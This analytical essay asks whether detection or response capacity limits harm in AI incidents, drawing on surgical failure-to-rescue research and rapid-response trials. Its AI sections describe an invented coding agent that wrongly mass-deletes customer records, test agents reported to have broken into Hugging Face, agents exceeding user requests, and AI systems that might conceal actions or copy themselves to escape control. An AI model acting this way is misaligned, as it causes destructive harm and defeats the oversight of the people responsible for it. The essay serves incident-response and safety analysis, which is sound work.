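# Detection and response capacity in AI incidents: which one limits safety

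## The question, and the stages of an incident

Surgical death rates vary considerably between hospitals, and hospitals have usually tried to lower them by preventing complications such as infections and bleeding. Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009), in *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery*, found that complications were about as common in American hospitals with high death rates as in those with low ones, but that patients who had a complication were almost twice as likely to die of it in the hospitals with high death rates. Medical researchers call such a death a failure to rescue. The failure-to-rescue rate is the share of patients with complications who die.

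The same pattern may hold for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or someone's use of it, causes harm or breaches a limit people have set for it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people should expect some incidents from the most advanced systems even with safeguards in place. The question is what determines how much harm an incident does. One hypothesis is that noticing the misbehaviour is no longer the main difficulty, and that safety now depends more on the capacity to stop the system, undo the harm and repair the fault. The idea comes from surgery, but nobody has established it for AI, and people who want wider monitoring or stronger isolation have reasons to doubt it.

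### One incident, stage by stage

An invented example will help define the terms. An online retailer assigns a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software on its own) to remove duplicate accounts from its customer database. At 02:10 the agent starts deleting accounts that aren't duplicates, about a hundred a minute, because it treats people who share an address as one person.

Prevention covers whatever might have kept the incident from starting. The developer could have trained the model to ask before destroying anything. Such training is part of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The retailer could have run the agent on a copy of the database in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep a model's actions from reaching other systems.

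Detection happens when a signal of the problem reaches someone who could act on it. The retailer has a monitor, a program (often itself an AI model) that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags suspicious ones. At 02:14 the monitor sends an alert to the night-duty engineer's phone. If it had only written a line in a log that nobody opened, that would not have counted as detection.

Recognition comes when someone understands what the signal means and how serious it is. The alert reports a high volume of delete commands. The engineer knows that a clean-up is running that night, assumes it is the cause, and puts the phone down. She doesn't check which records are being deleted until 03:30, when a customer complains about a vanished account. Such delays are common. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity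 Risk Management*, the US government's guidance on cybersecurity incidents, that it often takes further analysis to tell whether a suspicious event is an incident at all. In June 2026, staff at the AI developer OpenAI investigated an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop. Two weeks later, agents in tests of the same kind broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

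Everything after recognition is response, and it begins with a decision. The retailer's rules do not let the night engineer stop an agent that is working on the live system. She has to reach the head of operations, who picks up at 04:15 and agrees to stop it. The retailer lacks response capacity here, meaning the people, authority, tools and rehearsed plans that determine how quickly and fully it can respond.

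Containment stops the harm from continuing or spreading. At 04:20, after the agent has deleted 13,000 records, the engineer cancels its access to the database and the deletions end.

| Interval | Minutes | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the fault to detection | 4 | 400 |
| Detection to recognition | 76 | 7,600 |
| Recognition to decision | 45 | 4,500 |
| Decision to containment | 5 | 500 |

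Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model, product or system that lacked the fault. The retailer restores its database from the midnight backup, which recovers the customer records but erases every order placed since then. If the fault is in the model itself, the developer can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (its learned numbers) saved earlier in training.

Remediation removes the cause and repairs the damage. Staff rebuild the lost orders from payment records, correct the rule about shared addresses and narrow what the agent may delete. Notifying the affected customers is also part of the response. If staff don't correct the rule, the agent will delete the same customers the next night. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system that builds detection, containment and recovery into a single AI agent, shows on a small scale that incidents recur more often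 when the component that turns each incident into a new rule for the agent is switched off. For AI systems that actively resist control, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original situation.

How much of an incident counts as detection depends on where one draws the lines between stages. The government guidance puts both finding and analysing a possible attack under "Detect", so detection would include the engineer's 76 minutes and take 80 of the 130 minutes. Medical writers usually count recognition as part of rescue, which would leave 4 minutes for detection and 126 for everything else. One could therefore use the same incident to argue that either detection or response is the limit, which is a good reason to treat recognition as a separate stage.

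### What makes a constraint binding

The binding constraint is the stage at which an equal extra effort would now reduce harm the most. Economists use the same idea for countries with slow growth. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, asked how a government should choose among reforms when it cannot carry out all of them. In their model each distortion in the economy, numbered j, has a size τⱼ and a weight λⱼ. The weight is the direct gain in welfare from making that distortion slightly smaller. If u is the welfare of the average person, then

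du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + (effects on the other distorted activities).

Hausmann and colleagues advise governments to target the distortion with the largest λ, which may not be the one with the largest τ. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but removing the tax may do almost nothing for growth if the main problem is that firms have little desire to invest.

Similarly, a stage of an incident can be weak without being the binding constraint. The retailer's monitor is crude because it counts delete commands and has no information about customers, but a perfect monitor would have saved at most 400 of the 13,000 records. The longest stage isn't necessarily the binding constraint either. Suppose a week's work could either make alerts clearer, cutting recognition from 76 minutes to 50, or set up a rule letting the night engineer stop any agent herself, cutting the decision from 45 minutes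 to 5. The alerts would save 2,600 records and the rule 4,000, so the decision is the binding constraint even though recognition takes longer.

The bracket in the equation matters too. If the retailer makes its monitor more sensitive, the engineer will get more false alarms and may take longer to spot the real one. Sometimes one improvement doesn't help without another. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, rated 13 of 65 capabilities that a government might need in an AI crisis. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would make the response fail. They rated each capability at most twice and treat the numbers as illustrative. Still, the structure is plausible, and it makes a single bottleneck hard to identify, because filling only one of two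 such gaps would achieve nothing.

The limiting factor can also change. Once the night engineer has her rule, clearer alerts become the more useful improvement. If the agent had wiped the whole database with a single command and no backup existed, only prevention would have helped.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Three claims that are easy to conflate each need their own evidence: that response is weak, that it is weaker than detection, and that the next unit of effort should go to response.

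The claim that response is weak is the easiest to support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists kinds of incident that existing practice largely doesn't cover, including model theft and misalignment, where a system acts against its developers' intentions. The Singapore Consensus mentions "implementation gaps" in incident response. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports the view of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that the UK government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis. None of these sources compares response with anything else.

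Showing that response is weaker than detection requires measuring both on a common scale, such as the minutes lost or the share of incidents that go wrong at each stage. General surveys of the field do not do this, and they report weaknesses in detection as well as response. *AI Security Priorities* says that the neglected incidents it describes lack clear pathways for both detection and remediation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on the warning signs, no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency, and containment that may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. In that last case, late detection would cause the poor response.

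Even proof that response is the weaker stage would not settle where to spend the next month of work. A stage may lag because it is hard to improve. Removing a learned behaviour from a model could be that hard, while a stage that already works fairly well could still have an easy fix that nobody has made. Anyone who argues for working on response next therefore needs to explain what that work would achieve.

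### The rival answers

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that extra effort would now do the most good if it went into shared plans and the ability to coordinate. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on testing what models can do, setting conditions for their release and limiting their use. They contain little on how developers, cloud providers and governments would act together once those measures fail, and even prevention that is 99% reliable is unlikely to contain everything. Companies will invest too little in coordination on their own, because they bear the costs while the benefits spread over everyone. Mengesha makes a large concession, however, that prevention still matters most for existential risk, the risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Gruetzemacher similarly complains that nearly all research concerns alignment and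 prevention, and very little deals with what to do after people have lost control of a system. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection, however, so it cannot show whether detection or response is further behind.

Those who want wider monitoring see its absence in many places as the problem. The evaluation group METR keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which AI agents went beyond what their users had asked for. In none of them did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase its logs, so routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied". After OpenAI found problems with an unreleased model that it was using internally, its employee Dean Ball saw "careful measurement and monitoring" as the solution. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This only partly supports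 the case for better detection, because the June alert also reached staff and they let the test continue.

Others think that detection and response both come too late, and that safety depends on how a system is built and what it can reach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, argues that a developer who keeps patching one issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the kind of systems found in nuclear plants, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Gruetzemacher emphasizes response but gives this view some support, arguing that some losses of control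 could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and that a response plan is useless where control cannot be regained.

Some people also doubt that isolation is enough. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch holes but cannot block everything a creative AI might do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a policy group, wants stronger containment but also preparation for cases where best practice fails. One can hold more than one of these views, though limited funding may force a choice between them.

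### An analogy, and what would test it

Ghaferi and colleagues compared how often surgical complications occur with how often patients die of them. For an AI incident, the equivalent would be comparing prevention with detection and response combined. They use "failure to rescue" to mean a failure to "recognize and treat" complications, which includes both detection and response. *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* cites a division of rescue into three tasks: recognise, relay and react. A ward where no nurse checks on the patient and a ward where the surgeon arrives too late will both have a high rate of failure to rescue. The surgical finding therefore can't support the claim that response limits AI safety more than detection does without further evidence that separates the two.

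Rescue rates also depend on how many complications hospitals find. *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) cites an American study in which hospitals that reported following more safety practices found more complications, but a smaller share of the patients who had them died. Hospitals that check more thoroughly probably find more mild cases, which would raise their rescue rate even if their care were no better. An AI company with more monitors could overestimate how well it responds to incidents for the same reason.

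Patients do not usually hide their symptoms to avoid treatment, whereas a capable AI system might conceal what it is doing or leave copies of itself elsewhere. But operators may be able to restore an AI system from a recent backup, which is impossible with a patient.

Evidence for the hypothesis would include incidents in which a clear warning reached the right person early but most of the harm came afterwards, companies with equally good monitoring but very different losses, and repairs that continued long after the engineers knew the cause. Evidence against it would include incidents discovered only because a stranger complained, and harm that was complete before any person could have acted. The cleanest test is to change one stage, leave the others alone and measure the harm, and hospitals have run trials of roughly that kind. Records of past AI incidents are weaker evidence, and they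 are biased in favour of the hypothesis because they include only incidents that somebody detected, which makes detection look better than it is.

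## Comparisons between hospitals

Silber and colleagues introduced failure to rescue, meaning death after a complication, in 1992. They studied 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who had planned gallbladder or prostate operations, and asked whether the factors that predict a complication also predict death once a patient has one. Complications depended mainly on the patient, while death after a complication depended more on the hospital and less on how ill the patient had been on admission. The overall death rate, which combines the two, depended on both patient and hospital.

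This made failure to rescue attractive as a way to judge hospitals, since a hospital that takes frail patients will see many complications however good its care is. But the idea was based on only two fairly routine operations. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes plans to repeat the work on a larger and more varied group of patients, including some having more complex surgery. Silber and colleagues later ranked 142 hospitals using the records of 74,647 general-surgery patients from 1991 and 1992. The ranking by death rate correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by failure to rescue, but at only 0.21 with the ranking by complications (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship).

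The 0.90 is high partly because deaths after complications count towards both the death rate and the failure-to-rescue rate. A hospital that happens to have more of these deaths one year will drop in both rankings. The complication rate has no such built-in link to deaths.

### How much of the gap comes from rescue

Ghaferi and colleagues carried out the best-known test. They used the records of 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007, from a programme in which American hospitals pool clinical data to compare their results. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the data came from more than 150 hospitals and covered only operations with a death rate above 1%, and hospitals with high and low death rates performed a similar mix of operations. Ghaferi and colleagues ranked the hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate, which allows for how ill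 each hospital's patients were, and divided them into five groups. The two extreme groups looked like this:

| | Lowest-mortality hospitals | Highest-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among all patients | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

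The hospitals with the most deaths recorded slightly fewer complications overall but slightly more major complications. No single type of complication varied significantly across the five groups.

One can use these figures to estimate how much of the gap in deaths comes from rescue. Let c be the share of patients who have a major complication, f the share of those patients who die (the failure-to-rescue rate), and u the share who die among everyone else. The overall death rate is then

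m = c·f + (1 − c)·u.

The gap between two groups of hospitals splits into three parts:

Δm = Δc·(f̄ − ū) + c̄·Δf + (1 − c̄)·Δu.

Δ means the difference between the groups, and a bar means their average. The term Δc·(f̄ − ū) is the part due to more frequent complications, c̄·Δf is the part due to worse rescue, and (1 − c̄)·Δu is the part due to deaths among patients with no recorded major complication.

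In the highest-mortality hospitals, 18.2% of patients had a major complication and 21.4% of those died, which makes 3.9 deaths per 100 operations. The corresponding figure for the lowest-mortality hospitals is 2.0. Deaths among patients without a recorded major complication add 3.0 and 1.5 per 100 operations, respectively. Of the total gap of 3.4 deaths per 100 operations, about 0.3 comes from more frequent complications, 1.5 from a higher death rate after complications, and 1.6 from more deaths among patients without a recorded major complication.

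So rescue explains about five times as much of the gap as complications do, which supports Ghaferi and colleagues' conclusion. But the two together leave almost half of the gap unexplained. Some of the deaths behind it may have followed a complication that counted as minor, and others a major one that nobody recorded.

The estimate is rough because 3.5% and 6.9% are adjusted death rates, meaning the rates expected if every group had treated equally ill patients. Multiplying a complication rate by a failure-to-rescue rate doesn't necessarily reproduce them, which could account for some of the unexplained 1.6. Sorting hospitals by death rate also inflates the part due to rescue, because some hospitals end up in the worst group through bad luck, and their extra deaths raise f while leaving c almost unchanged.

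A companion study of Medicare patients had a similar result. For six major operations, complication rates were 36.4% at the worst hospitals and 32.7% at the best, while failure-to-rescue rates were 16.7% and 6.8%, respectively (reported in Vetter, Goeddel and colleagues, 2013, *The Perioperative Surgical Home*).

Such comparisons may also miss the binding constraint, because they show the stages at which hospitals differ, which may not be the stages where more effort would save the most lives. A hospital in the highest-mortality group would save about 1.6 lives per 100 patients if it matched the best group's rescue rate, and about the same number if it instead halved its major complications. No group in the study had a complication rate anywhere near that low, so the comparison cannot show whether halving complications is feasible. Hospitals might all be equally bad at preventing complications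 that a new technique could prevent.

### Where later studies agree and disagree

Krautz, Gall and colleagues (2020), in *In-hospital mortality and failure to rescue following hepatobiliary surgery in Germany*, grouped hospitals by how many liver operations they did each year, which avoided the problem of sorting them by their deaths. The data covered all 31,114 operations of the relevant types in Germany from 2009 to 2015. After major operations, the adjusted death rate was 11.4% in hospitals that did at most 10 liver operations a year and 7.4% in those that did more than 100. Complications were no more common in the small hospitals (35% of patients, against 40% in the largest), but adjusted failure to rescue was 29.4% in the small hospitals and 21.4% in the largest.

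Krautz and colleagues attribute 70–80% of the extra deaths in the smallest hospitals to failure to rescue. This is consistent with the difference of eight percentage points in death rates among the 35–40% of patients who have complications, which accounts for about 3 of the 4 extra deaths per 100 operations. For less extensive liver operations, they found no clear link between volume and either deaths or rescue.

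Abe, Komori and colleagues (2020), in *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, studied 184,214 injured patients in Japan who had survived their first 48 hours in hospital. Hospitals with high death rates had higher rates of both complications (14.2% against 11.2% in hospitals with low death rates) and failure to rescue (13.6% against 7.4%). Abe and colleagues contrast this with planned surgery and argue that trauma hospitals need to work on both problems.

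They also published the raw counts, so we can apply the formula directly. The table gives the results in deaths per 100 patients. The German row also uses raw counts, so its gap is smaller than the adjusted gap of 4.

| Comparison | Gap in death rate | More frequent complications | Worse rescue | Deaths with no recorded complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaferi and colleagues, US surgery | 3.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
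| Krautz and colleagues, major liver surgery | 1.7 | −1.2 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Abe and colleagues, trauma | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Even in Japan, where complication rates clearly differed between hospitals, that difference explains less than a tenth of the gap in deaths, while differences in rescue explain about a third. Most of the gap comes from patients who died with no recorded complication, so the Japanese data are weak evidence for either explanation.

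A study of emergency bowel surgery in England is a more direct failure to replicate. *Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation* (Peacock, Yanni and colleagues, 2021) covered 6,413 patients, 16% of whom died in hospital. Rates of failure to rescue did not differ between hospitals with low, medium and high death rates, and Peacock and colleagues concluded that hospitals should concentrate on preventing complications.

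I don't think that conclusion follows from their results.

After Peacock and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, death rates varied between hospitals no more than chance would produce, so there was little real gap for either complications or rescue to explain. They suggest that a national audit, which has compared hospitals' care of these patients in recent years, may have reduced the differences in rescue. Between 2013 and 2017, the share of emergency bowel operations with consultant surgeons and anaesthetists present rose from 75% to 90%. The explanation is plausible, but the study has no data from before the audit to test it. The emergency setting alone can't explain the result either, because Peacock and colleagues cite an American study of emergency bowel operations that found worse rescue in hospitals with more deaths.

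*Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2014) analysed 4.4 million planned surgical admissions to 82 public hospitals in New South Wales, Australia, between 2002 and 2009. It compared the best and worst fifths of hospitals within groups of similar size. Among the large referral hospitals, complications ranged from 9.5 to 17.7 per 1,000 admissions and failure to rescue from 8.7% to 21.2%. In the next tier of hospitals, the adjusted complication rate was 5.3 times as high in the worst fifth as in the best, while failure to rescue was only 2.5 times as high.

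That is the opposite of the American pattern, but it doesn't show that complications caused the differences in deaths. Ou and colleagues ranked the hospitals separately on each measure, so the hospitals with the most complications may not be the ones where the most patients died.

In the largest recent test, Schwappach and colleagues examined 41,506 patients in Switzerland who had one of five kinds of serious complication between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 7,310 died. Among the 61 hospitals with at least 100 such patients, the adjusted odds of death were 3.1 times as high in the worst hospital as in the best. A patient with an 18% risk of death at an average hospital would have a risk of about 11% at the best and 28% at the worst.

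Differences between hospitals nevertheless accounted for only 3.4% of the total variation in who died. The two figures are compatible because the factor of 3.1 compares the extremes, while most hospitals were close to average and patients differed enormously. Schwappach and colleagues estimate that 1,045 deaths over the five years, about 15% of deaths in the sample, might be attributable to worse-than-average hospitals, with two hospitals accounting for 39% of these deaths. This is good evidence that rescue varies, but they didn't test whether complications vary as much, so the study doesn't show which matters more.

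Other studies have found that hospitals differ in both complication rates and rescue rates. *Effects of hospital facilities on patient outcomes after cancer surgery*, an international study, found major complications in 11.8% of patients at hospitals with three or fewer of the five facilities studied, and in 9.3% at hospitals with all five. The less equipped hospitals saved 63.0% of patients with a major complication, while the best equipped saved 82.7%. *Failure to Rescue After Resection of Perhilar Cholangiocarcinoma*, on surgery for a bile-duct cancer, reports that major complication rates ranged from 19% to 87% between hospitals and failure to rescue from 11% to 50%.

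The clearest evidence that the prevention of complications varies comes from ratings of surgeons' technique. *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions* (Mauler-Wittwer and Noble, 2022) describes a Michigan study in which surgeons rated videos of 20 colleagues performing weight-loss surgery, without knowing whom they were watching. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. This difference makes it unlikely that complications depend mostly on the patient.

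### What the records miss

Finding more mild complications can lower a hospital's failure-to-rescue rate considerably, even if no more patients survive. If 20 of a hospital's 100 patients with serious complications die, its rate is 20%. If the hospital also starts recording mild complications in 50 other patients, all of whom survive, the rate falls to 13%.

Something like this may have happened in New South Wales. Failure to rescue fell from 15.3% in 2006 to 12.8% in 2009, and Ou and colleagues suggest that new patient-safety programmes may have helped. But recorded complications rose over the same years from 13.4 to 15.0 per 1,000 admissions. Deaths after complications fell by only about 6% as a share of all admissions, while failure to rescue fell by 16%. The figures are unadjusted and patients were getting older, so some of the extra complications were probably real. Still, most of the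 apparent improvement came from the rise in recorded complications, and the death rate within 30 days of admission showed no clear trend over the whole study.

Deaths with no recorded complication are a bigger problem. They made up 172 of the 1,029 deaths in the English study and about 65% of those in the Japanese one. In New South Wales, the six complications on the researchers' list preceded only 38% of surgical deaths in hospital. In Switzerland the equivalent share averaged 55% but ranged from 31% to 89% between hospitals, so the same measure covers most deaths at one hospital and a minority at another.

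Peacock and colleagues suggest that these deaths may have been unavoidable, or may have followed complications that staff failed to record. The second possibility matters for comparing detection with response. If nobody notices a complication before the patient dies, the death may never enter the failure-to-rescue rate, which would then leave out some of the worst failures of detection. Schwappach and colleagues warn that smaller hospitals may miss complications in this way when a patient deteriorates quickly.

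The German study suffers less from this problem. Krautz and colleagues identified many complications through the treatment they required, such as more than 48 hours on a ventilator. Hospitals record treatments carefully to be paid for them. More than 90% of deaths after major liver surgery followed a complication on their list. With this method, however, a hospital that is quick to put patients on ventilators will appear to have more complications, and if it ventilates patients who would have survived anyway, it will also appear better at rescue.

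It is also difficult to adjust for how ill each hospital's patients are. Silber and colleagues found that failure to rescue depended less on the patient than complications did, but the patient still matters. In the Swiss data, patients over 85 had about six times the odds of death of those under 45, even after adjustment for their other conditions. Patients with shock or cardiac arrest had almost six times the odds of death of those with a blood clot. A hospital that receives the sickest patients from elsewhere can therefore have a poor rate despite good care. Administrative records contain diagnoses but often little about how severe they were, and Schwappach and colleagues say there is no reliable way to separate differences in patients, in record-keeping and in care.

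In small hospitals, chance can outweigh all of this. If a hospital treats 100 patients with complications and its true failure-to-rescue rate is 18%, luck alone could easily produce a rate from about 10% to 26%. Among the large New South Wales hospitals, the best fifth had no deaths after complications of hip replacement and the worst fifth had a rate of 15.8%. But only about 9,000 patients had the operation over eight years, and fewer than 3% of them had a complication. In Japan, the correlation between a hospital's failure-to-rescue rate and its death rate was 0.07 across all hospitals, and it rose to 0.28 when Abe and colleagues left out hospitals with fewer than 20 patients with complications. The complication rate had a correlation of 0.27 with the death rate either way.

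Researchers can reduce the effect of chance by pulling the estimates for small hospitals towards the average, as Schwappach and colleagues did. But the results then depend on the statistical model. Only 32 of the 61 Swiss hospitals kept the same classification (better than expected, as expected or worse) under all three models they tried.

### What hospitals with better rescue have

The most studied characteristic is volume, the number of operations a hospital performs. *Failure to rescue following anatomical lung resection* (Gómez-Hernández, Rivas and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Spain, failure-to-rescue rates were 20.3% in hospitals doing fewer than 120 lung operations a year and 10.1% in busier ones. *Geographic Variation of Failure-to-Rescue in Public Acute Hospitals in New South Wales* (Assareh, Ou and colleagues, 2014) cites another study by Ghaferi and colleagues, in which small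 hospitals had only slightly more complications than large ones (1.17 times the odds) but were much worse at rescuing patients who had them.

A high volume of patients cannot itself save anyone, so busy hospitals must have something else that does. Peacock and colleagues list characteristics that earlier studies had linked to better rescue, including more nurses per patient, more than 20 intensive-care beds, better cover by doctors, and teams that respond to deteriorating patients. Abe and colleagues add intensive-care specialists and doctors on site overnight. These are forms of response capacity, but several also help with detection, since a nurse with fewer patients can check each one more often.

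Mauler-Wittwer and Noble describe a pattern that supports the explanation. After lung surgery, patients need long and demanding care from nurses and intensive-care staff, and their death rate depended more on how many operations the hospital did than on how many the surgeon did. After surgery on the neck arteries, patients go home quickly, and the surgeon's own volume mattered more. This difference would be less likely if busy hospitals did better only because they attracted healthier patients.

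Even so, none of these studies shows that adding nurses or beds would save lives. Good hospitals may attract more patients, in which case quality causes volume. In the German hospitals with the highest volume, 44% of patients were 65 or older, compared with 58% in the smallest hospitals. Krautz and colleagues argue that the steady fall in deaths from each volume group to the next suggests a causal effect, but a steady change in the kind of patient could produce the same pattern. Well-staffed hospitals also tend to have more equipment and more specialists, so it is hard to tell which of these helps.

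Two of the studies found the opposite relationship with size. In New South Wales, large referral hospitals had higher failure-to-rescue rates than smaller ones, perhaps because they receive the most complex cases. In Switzerland, busier hospitals also did worse. Leaving out transferred patients hardly changed the order of the hospitals, so transfers don't seem to explain the result. Schwappach and colleagues suggest that large hospitals may have more trouble with communication and coordination, so more staff might not help if the right person is hard to reach. Trials that introduce a rapid-response team in some hospitals but not others can test such explanations more directly.

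### Recognition and treatment in a single rate

Failure to rescue covers recognition as well as treatment. Vetter and colleagues report that patients on ordinary wards usually show signs of physical decline for hours before a serious event, and conclude that slow recognition plays a major part in failure to rescue. If they are right, much of the gap that Ghaferi and colleagues found could reflect differences in how quickly staff notice problems, and the surgical evidence would then support investing in detection as much as in response.

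Complications and rescue are also hard to separate. Ou and colleagues point out that a high rate of cardiac arrest may result from staff missing earlier signs of deterioration. Yet their measure, like the Swiss one, counts the arrest as the complication and covers only the response after it. In Switzerland, shock or cardiac arrest accounted for 31% of the patients with complications and 51% of the deaths. Some of these patients probably had a treatable problem hours earlier that the hospital didn't notice or didn't treat in time.

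To separate detection from response, researchers would need to know when the first abnormal sign appeared, when someone understood it and when treatment began. The Japanese database doesn't record the date of a complication, and Abe and colleagues had no data on the treatment that followed.

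## Trials that changed recognition or response in hospitals

Trials can separate recognition from treatment better than comparisons between hospitals can. Most such trials concern rapid-response systems, which hospitals introduced to reach deteriorating patients on ordinary wards before their hearts stop.

A rapid-response system has two parts. The afferent limb is the ward staff who notice that a patient is getting worse and call for help. The efferent limb is the team that comes, which usually includes a doctor and a nurse from intensive care. Hospitals give ward staff simple criteria for calling. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) describes the criteria at Dandenong Hospital in Australia, which include a pulse above 130 beats a minute, blood pressure that stays below 90 despite treatment, and simply being concerned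 about the patient.

The afferent limb covers detection and recognition, but also the decision to call the team, which is part of the response. So a patient can go without the team even when everyone at the bedside knows something is wrong.

### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. The trial randomised whole hospitals because a team serves every ward. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) describes two months of baseline measurements, four months in which staff learned the calling criteria from lectures, videos and posters, and six months with the team in operation. The training covered when to call but not how to treat an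 unstable patient.

Hospitals with the new team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. But hospitals with the team had 5.31 of these events per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.86 in the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). None of the three components differed clearly either.

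Staff never called the team for many patients who met the criteria. They had called it for only 30% of those who later went to intensive care. Buist and colleagues give somewhat different figures, drawn from one of the trial's more detailed tables. They report that staff made no call before 30% of the cardiac arrests in which the warning signs had lasted more than 15 minutes, and none before half of the unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths.

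A rough calculation shows why missed calls matter. If staff call the team for a share q of the patients heading for a serious event, and the team prevents the event in a share e of those patients, then events fall by q × e. The trial was designed to detect a 30% fall, which at q = 30% would have required the team to prevent the event in every patient it saw. The true q was probably higher, since the 30% leaves out patients who recovered on the ward because the team came. Even after correcting for this, a team that prevented half the events among its patients would have reduced the total by only about 23%.

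The trial was also too small. The investigators had expected 18 hospitals to be enough, but bad outcomes were rarer than they had assumed and varied more between hospitals. They later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. The results are compatible with anything from 2.4 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more.

Contamination is another possible explanation. Staff in the comparison hospitals may have read about emergency teams, and their existing cardiac-arrest teams often did the same job informally. Across all 23 hospitals, cardiac arrests fell from 2.08 to 1.47 per 1,000 admissions during the trial, and unexpected deaths from 1.63 to 1.11. These declines could have occurred because the comparison hospitals partly adopted the idea, or because care was improving for unrelated reasons.

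MERIT's four months of preparation may not have been long enough to change habits. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared for 12 months and then had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times the rate in MERIT. But patients recovering from major surgery probably need more calls than average, so the longer preparation may explain only part of the difference.

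The trial also counted an unplanned admission to intensive care as a bad outcome, and about four-fifths of the bad outcomes at hospitals with the new team included one. A good team should often move a deteriorating patient to intensive care, so the trial probably counted some successes as failures.

The teams may not have helped much. MERIT is weak evidence about what a team can do once it arrives, but good evidence that creating a team doesn't ensure staff will call it.

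### Why staff did not call

Buist and colleagues examined in detail the death of a previously healthy 47-year-old man at Dandenong in 2001, after a chest operation. He had a fast pulse and low blood pressure for 14 hours, but nobody called the hospital's emergency team, which had existed since 1996.

Detection worked in this case. Nurses recorded the abnormal readings and called a junior doctor, who came promptly, recognised that the patient was short of fluid and began treating him. Over the 14 hours, four junior doctors worried about him and knew he met the criteria. Each either left the problem to the next shift or referred it to the registrar, the next doctor up the hierarchy. The nurses were reluctant to bypass the doctors, and staff said he looked "too well" for an emergency call.

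The hospital then worked mainly on getting staff to call the team. It used the case in lectures to new doctors, trained registrars in simulated emergencies, and expanded the role of intensive-care nurses whom ward staff could consult when they weren't sure whether to call. Cardiac arrests fell from 2.4 per 1,000 admissions in 2000 to 0.66 in 2005, while calls to the team rose by 46%.

This is weaker support for working on calls than it looks, because Dandenong had no comparison hospital. Its training also encouraged doctors to record when a patient should not be resuscitated, which by itself reduces the number of cardiac arrests. The number of calls can't be the whole explanation, because the 311 calls in 2005 come to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, the same rate as in MERIT. If the programme did work, staff may have called earlier or for the right patients, or the registrars may have treated patients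 better. Buist and colleagues also think regular feedback on missed calls made staff more careful.

### What reviews of rapid-response teams add

*Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence for an international resuscitation committee. Of 56 non-randomised studies, 39 found significantly fewer cardiac arrests after hospitals introduced a rapid-response system, but none of the three randomised trials did. One of those trials is MERIT, which the review cites through a commentary.

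Another of the three trials shows how the non-randomised studies could mislead. In this trial, conducted in a middle-income country, the share of patients who needed resuscitation fell from 4.86% to 3.61% after a critical-care team began visiting the wards. After adjustment for trends over time and differences between wards, the estimated effect was zero, though with wide uncertainty. A simple before-and-after study would have attributed the entire fall to the team. Another review, *Effects of a rapid response team on patient outcomes*, found mostly positive but inconsistent results across 61 studies, 47 of which used this design.

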